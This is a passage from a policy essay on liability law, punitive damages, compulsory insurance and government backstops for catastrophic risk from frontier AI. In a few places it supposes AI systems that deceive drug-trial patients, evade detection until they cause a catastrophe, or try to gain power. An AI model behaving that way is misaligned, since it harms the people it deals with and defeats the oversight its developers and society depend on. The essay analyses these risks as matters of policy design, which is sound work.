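- N is the expected non-compensable harm, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or deploying the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensation.
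- CT is the total compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the non-compensable risk. If halving the expected injuries also halves that risk, EP is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, N is $80 billion. Suppose the drug trial causes $200 million of harm and one patient suffered $2 million of it. If that patient's injury has average elasticity, the punitive damages are

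S = $80 billion × ($2 million / $200 million) × 1 = $800 million

This is 400 times the patient's compensation. Weil suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would not weaken the developer's incentive.

Now suppose half the harm came from deception, with an elasticity of 1, and half from ordinary dosing errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. A patient with $2 million of harm would receive about $1.33 billion in punitive damages if the harm came from deception and about $267 million if it came from a dosing error. The total is still $80 billion, because the elasticities only change how the plaintiffs divide it.

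Weil's post is ambiguous about CT. Weil first defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has "actually done." If the drug-trial accident had a 10% chance of happening, the expected harm was $20 million, and using that figure instead of the actual $200 million makes the total bill ten times higher.

| Chance of extinction | N | Total bill if CT is the harm that occurred | Total bill if CT is the harm expected in advance |
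|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $800 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |

In the middle row, basing damages on the harm that occurred gives the developer a 10% chance of an $80 billion bill. Its expected charge is then $8 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. Basing damages on the harm expected in advance raises the bill to $800 billion, which makes the expected charge the correct $80 billion, but the developer may be unable to pay that bill.

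A later example in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) uses the harm that occurred. An AI system causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, and it had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is $2 billion (0.2% of $1 trillion), and each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. The awards add up to N, with no adjustment for the chance that the accident would never happen. But the adjustment is necessary to meet Weil's stated goal, which is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

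With the adjustment, even a very rich developer could be judgment-proof. If it had $300 billion in assets and a 10% chance of a warning shot, its expected payment could not exceed $30 billion. It would bear the full expected harm only if its chance of causing extinction were below about 1 in 2.7 million. Filan points out that many people who worry about AI put the risk far higher, although their estimates are usually for AI development as a whole rather than for a single system.

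The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a simpler scheme called "foom liability." Courts would use a checklist of ways that AI could kill everyone and multiply damages by a fixed factor for each item that an accident matched. With a factor of 2, damages would be 64 times as high for an accident that matched six items as for one that matched none. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil replies that the items are often matters of degree and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. But a checklist would be more predictable, and Weil would welcome a simple formula that approximated the right damages, which a legislature could require juries to use.

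### Constitutional limits

The US Supreme Court has limited punitive damages under the Due Process Clause, which protects defendants from arbitrary punishment. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a car buyer whose compensatory damages were $4,000, a ratio of 500 to 1. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, and the penalties for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the patient's $2 million would support $18 million in punitive damages, while the formula produces $800 million.

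An older case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more favorable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, and several justices took account of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that scheme was deliberate, whereas Weil wants punitive damages to apply to developers who may have been careful. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also said that potential harm counts only if it is harm to the plaintiff. The patient's share of the $80 billion extinction risk is a one-in-a-million chance of losing a life valued at $10 million, or $10, and the rest is harm to other people.

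Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, lists four criticisms of the plan, the first being that it is novel and risks violating due process. Weil answers that a statute could warn developers in advance, which may satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice. But a warning would not obviously solve the problem of punishing a company for harm to people outside the case. The due process objection could stop the plan in the United States more easily than any other, even if a legislature supported the plan.

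### Estimating the risk

To estimate N, Weil would have experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. For example, a 1% chance of being capable and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that way would give a risk of one in a million. The sum of these risks is a minimum, because the experts might have missed some of the ways.

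Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised and highly variable. If the developer's expert put the risk of extinction at one in a billion and the plaintiffs' expert put it at one in a million, the jury would have to choose an award between $80 million and $80 billion. Weil replies that random errors do little harm, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is true only if they can pay the awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $80 billion, but juries are equally likely to award nothing or $160 billion. A developer with $80 billion in assets would expect to pay only $40 billion.

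Weil also argues that any policy to reduce AI risk needs some estimate of the danger, and that juries have an advantage over regulators because they have seen the system fail. But under Weil's method, experts may use the accident to decide which dangers to study, but may not use it to raise their estimates of how likely those dangers were. Regulators can also often use a rougher estimate. For example, to require a $10 million safety test, they only need to know that it would prevent more than $10 million of expected harm.

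### Missing warning shots

Trout's second criticism is that accidents related to the largest risks may be hard to find. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to avoid detection until it did. Weil told Filan that some dangerous systems would probably reveal themselves through failed attempts to gain power, or because they pursued only a short-term goal. The accidents would not have to happen for the plan to work, as long as developers thought them likely. But Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the plan would not work for catastrophes unlikely to be preceded by warning shots.

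Developers could also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a system not to deceive patients in drug trials while leaving it willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil recognizes this but says that, under the formula, preventing some of the small accidents would not reduce a developer's expected punitive damages unless N also fell. That holds only if CT is the harm expected in advance. If CT is the harm that occurred, cutting the chance of the drug-trial accident from 10% to 1% would reduce the expected punitive charge from $8 billion to $800 million, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same. If CT is the expected harm, the expected charge would nominally remain $80 billion, but the bill after an accident would rise to $8 trillion, which no developer could pay.

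The elasticities don't solve this problem either. If every accident were only weakly connected to the risk of extinction, every elasticity would be low, but their ratios would still average 1. The developer would owe the full N even though preventing the accidents would do almost nothing to reduce it.

Trout's last criticism is that punitive damages would send developers a weak and confusing signal about what to fix, so they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. That seems plausible because the size of the damages depends so heavily on which expert the jury believes. Trout would instead have a government insurance program charge developers a risk-based fee in advance.

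### Insuring punitive damages

Some developers might ignore the threat of punitive damages because they consider a catastrophe impossible. Weil would therefore require liability insurance, so that a developer would also have to convince a more cautious insurer. But California and New York forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the principle that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Other states, including Delaware, allow it. Where the ban applied, an insurer would have a financial reason to examine the risk of a drug-trial accident but not the risk of a catastrophe, because the developer would have to pay the much larger punitive damages itself, as far as its assets allowed.

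The principle behind these bans doesn't apply well to damages that require no wrongdoing, so a legislature that adopted Weil's plan could make an exception to the bans. That exception would be one more legal change the plan needs.

### Should liability law be central?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law, which covers lawsuits over accidents, should mostly fill gaps until the government can regulate frontier AI properly. They doubted that it could handle very large harms or change quickly enough, and worried that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replied that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI, because regulators know less about AI than developers do and are better at requiring established safety practices than at making companies look for new ones. A developer that expects to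 pay for all the risk it creates has a reason to look for better safety methods itself, or to delay a release until they exist.

Weil argues that strict liability would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can reward wider benefits with subsidies. This assumes that courts set damages roughly correctly. Damages set a hundred times too high could stop much useful work. Weil agrees that courts may be too slow, and wants legislators to settle the rules before the first major case.

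Even with the right rules, liability has gaps. Weil acknowledges that victims may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in their country, and that governments respond weakly to lawsuits. Victims also could not realistically sue over election interference, or over a company publishing research that pushed its rivals to take more risks.

The two sides have since moved somewhat closer on the largest risks. Weil now wants "targeted public oversight" of dangers that insurance premiums don't reflect, while keeping punitive damages for near misses. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has become more critical of liability, calling it "actively perverse" in some respects, and points out that society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own systems. Weil's formula could further discourage them from looking, because a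 developer that tested for dangerous behavior and found it would be giving future plaintiffs evidence for a higher N. Weil would also count what a developer should have known, but plaintiffs would find that harder to prove than a test result in the company's files.

The arithmetic supports a larger role for regulation where the possible harm is greatest, because developers are least able to pay for such harm and the estimates are least reliable. The Trump administration has taken the opposite approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But existing law includes neither of the changes Weil considers necessary. If the patients in the drug trial sued today, they would probably have to prove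 negligence or a defect to receive compensation, and malice or recklessness to receive punitive damages.

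## Compulsory insurance and government backstops

A developer can pay only what it has, however well courts set damages. Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to the developer's, and industry or government backstops could cover some losses above the policy limit.

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one voluntarily. Suppose it has $10 billion in assets and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $30 billion of harm. Without insurance, its expected loss is $10 million a year. Insuring the whole $30 billion would cost at least $30 million a year, and two thirds of that would protect the victims instead of the developer. If the law required the policy, the developer would have to pay for all the expected harm, and the insurer could lose $30 billion if it misjudged the risk.

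### Insurers or auditors

Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory insurance for frontier developers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would assess each developer's risk using its computing power, safety tests and the ways it deploys its models, and would charge more where the evidence was unclear. Each policy would cover a developer's whole business for a year, but a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

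Weil offers this as an alternative to independent verification organizations, private auditors that a government licenses to certify AI developers. Under most current proposals, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. Weil compares this to the position of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis depended on fees from the companies whose securities they rated. An auditor may win more customers by being lenient, but an insurer that does the same has to pay more claims.

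Supporters of the auditor model point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for over a century and now charges the manufacturers. Weil replies that fire insurers originally backed the laboratory because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers' fees do little harm today because people who buy a toaster want honest tests, since it might injure them, but much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product.

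Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in auditors than in compulsory insurance. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors that report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organization, but it failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five approved auditors, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance.

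The two models can also work together. CSIS wants governments to license auditors so that insurers can see how their customers use AI. If the insurer hired the auditor, as Weil suggests, the auditor would answer to a company that loses money when the audit is wrong.

Weil acknowledges, however, that premiums, like bond coupons, would barely reflect the most extreme risks. The proposal would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep government oversight of the risks they don't price. That oversight would need some of the technical expertise that Weil hoped the government could do without.

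### Trout's two mandates

The effect of an insurance mandate depends heavily on its design. In the 2025 study of insurers' record, Trout contrasts a poor design with a better one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
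| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Barred for threats such as infrastructure collapse and biological attacks |
| Captives owned by one company | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | High rating required |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate, but mostly to wait and see what claims arrive. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. The largest companies would insure themselves through their captives, which would add no independent judgment of the risk.

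The narrow mandate would have more effect but might leave developers unable to find an insurer. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few would sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6–10% of the limit per year. Private supply would probably fail much above $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit. Premiums of 6–10% would cover a full loss every 10 to 17 years, which suggests that insurers would be charging heavily for uncertainty. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30–50 million a year, and $2 billion would cost $120–200 million.

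To fill the gap, Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If five developers shared a $2 billion claim equally, each would pay $400 million. The mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. Either body would probably have a monopoly, which would help it justify spending on safety research because no competing insurer could take advantage of the results.

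The nuclear industry provides some evidence that mutuals can discipline their members. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a mutual that requires reactor operators to join an industry body that inspects their plants. When one operator ignored the body's warnings, the body took its warnings to the operator's board and the nuclear regulator, and the operator's chief executive lost their job. AI developers compete much more directly than electric utilities do, so they may be less willing to let rivals' engineers inspect their systems.

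A monopoly insurer could also have a reason to keep safety standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry, so an insurer of the whole industry might pay fewer claims if that practice stayed lax. Trout prefers strict liability partly because it removes this incentive.

### Whether insurers improve safety

Weil's and Trout's plans assume that insurers would make developers more careful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security. They mostly rely on questionnaires, which often fail to show whether a company has properly set up protections such as encryption. Insurers base most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may save nothing on insurance.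 Closer inspection might help, but insurers worry that customers would leave for a less demanding competitor.

Cyber insurers have trouble learning which protections work. After a breach, the lawyers that insurers provide may discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping customers avoid liability without making their systems much safer. They want governments to require incident reports first, so that insurers and regulators have data.

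Trout replies that even crude premiums can discourage companies from taking too much risk. If the premium rises with computing power, a developer pays more to train larger models, although it gets no discount for training them carefully. Insurers can also refuse to cover customers that lack specific protections, as many cyber insurers do when a customer lacks multi-factor authentication. This second point is weaker because Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence suggests that insurers often can't tell how well a customer has implemented a protection.

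A better reply for Trout is the example of nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums. It has few customers and a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so it can inspect strictly without fear of losing business. Trout's narrow mandate would create similar conditions for AI. But reactor inspectors can draw on decades of experience with designs that change slowly. An AI insurer could inspect just as thoroughly and still not know which safeguards prevent a catastrophe.

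### Developers richer than their insurers

Compulsory insurance would add little to what the largest companies can already pay in damages. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to support all their policies, including those for fires and hurricanes. In 2025 Trout put the market values of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the low trillions of dollars each, and thought any of them could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that a single company can insure privately. A $2 billion policy could even make such a company less careful, because the insurer would pay for harm that the company would otherwise have to pay for.

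The main benefit would have to come from the insurer's scrutiny. Trout argues that AI companies race for market share, spend too little on safety research that would also help their rivals, and may have overconfident founders. A premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly bill set by an outsider. Trout would therefore also bar captives, even for companies that could easily pay.

A company's market value is a poor measure of what it could pay after a catastrophe. It reflects expected profits, which could disappear if customers left or governments banned the product. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has $100 billion in cash and other spare assets. If an accident reduced the value of the rest of the company to $300 billion, it could pay at most about $400 billion. Money held by an outside insurer would be safer because it doesn't depend on the developer's share price. A mutual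 would offer less of this protection, since an accident at one member could reduce the value of all of them.

### The Price-Anderson Act

Many proposals for covering losses above private insurance borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe its three layers. Private insurers pay the first $500 million or so, reactor operators collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Operators pay into the middle layer only after an accident, and all of them must contribute, whichever reactor failed.

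This summary overstates what the Act provides for the top layer. The Act limits the industry's liability to the total of the first two layers. For losses above that total, it commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action Congress considers necessary to compensate the public, but it sets no money aside and guarantees no automatic payment. The table applies the same layers to two AI catastrophes. The larger loss, $16 trillion, is an estimate of what Covid cost the United States.

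| Source of payment | $30 billion loss | $16 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The industry collectively | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Unpaid unless Congress acts | $16.5 billion (55%) | $15.99 trillion (99.9%) |

Congress could easily raise $16.5 billion, but $16 trillion is about three years of federal revenue, and the crisis would probably reduce that revenue. The middle layer would also be harder to fund for AI, because $13 billion is about $140 million each for roughly 95 American reactors but $2.6 billion each for five frontier developers.

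### Other ways to share the largest losses

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Suppose an accident causes $100 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $40 billion. If four other developers have risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion of the remaining $60 billion. If the riskiest of the four had halved its score before the accident, it would owe $15 billion.

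Friedman hopes this would lead developers to monitor each other and share safety tools. But the suggested risk score uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its caution. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one. Large developers might also use safety as an excuse to keep smaller competitors out, especially since Friedman suggests exempting developers' safety agreements from antitrust law.

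The federal terrorism insurance program, which Congress created in 2002, shares insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. It limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, about 0.6% of a $16 trillion loss. The program can cover cyberattacks, but an AI accident that didn't involve terrorism would not qualify. Weil points out that Congress could set a higher limit for AI. That would strengthen the promise of compensation to victims, but taxpayers would still have to fund it.

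CSIS prefers the Price-Anderson structure to the terrorism program because developers and insurers would lose their own money before the government paid. It wants Congress to prepare an AI backstop now but activate it in stages, once better incident data show which losses the market cannot cover. The law would define which kinds of model failure count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS cites Merck's insurance dispute over the NotPetya cyberattack, which lasted until 2024, as a warning about unclear terms. Staging reduces the risk of a badly designed program, but a catastrophe could happen before the backstop takes effect.

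### Government indemnity priced by experts

A government could also charge developers in advance for the risks that nobody else will cover. In the 2024 paper that criticized Weil's punitive damages, Trout proposed a compulsory indemnity program in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would be $160 million if a run had a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, and $16 billion if the chance were 1 in 1,000.

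Officials would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. Trout would pay the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and answers that prove more common than the group predicted earn more. For example, if the group expects 10% of experts to choose a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 30% do, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

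This method rewards experts for honesty, but they can still be wrong, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout also criticizes the government's old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output and did not reward operators for any other precaution. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which would have the same flaw unless the fee also varied with each developer's safety practices.

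For the worst disasters, the program would function as a tax on risk, since no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the tax would not depend on a smaller AI accident happening first. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research.

### Moral hazard

Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism program as a subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. CSIS argues that an AI backstop would cost nothing if the market could cover the losses and it never had to pay. That argument leaves out the harm if developers took more risks because they expected government help.

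However, developers may already expect such help. A government cannot convincingly promise to abandon disaster victims or let an essential company fail, so it provides an informal backstop for free. If it made the backstop formal, it could charge fees and require safety measures in return. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit. But no American reactor accident has come close to exhausting the private layers of coverage, so the profit doesn't show that the fees matched the risk.

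Limits on liability create a similar problem. Investors and insurers like them because they make the possible loss predictable, and Trout argues that they do little harm if they are well above what a developer could pay. Trout suggests that raising a limit far beyond $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care. But doing less may be the right response to a very dangerous project. If a project has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $16 billion, but a developer with a $200 billion limit would expect to pay at most $200 million.

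### Developers' positions

Frontier developers differ on regulation and liability. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would restrict lawsuits over very large harms. Anthropic has concentrated on preventing dangerous releases. In October 2026 it gave US lawmakers its own draft safety bill, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). It also told California's governor that officials should be able to ask courts to block risky models, according to *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026).

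In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to stop dangerous training runs (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These measures would give insurers better evidence about each developer, but they would not add money to pay victims.

Employees of both companies helped write Trout and colleagues' report, which recommends a mutual insurer for frontier developers and supports government backstops, though neither company has endorsed the report. Anthropic has a financial reason to want more cover. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, its insurance did not pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had promised to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit.
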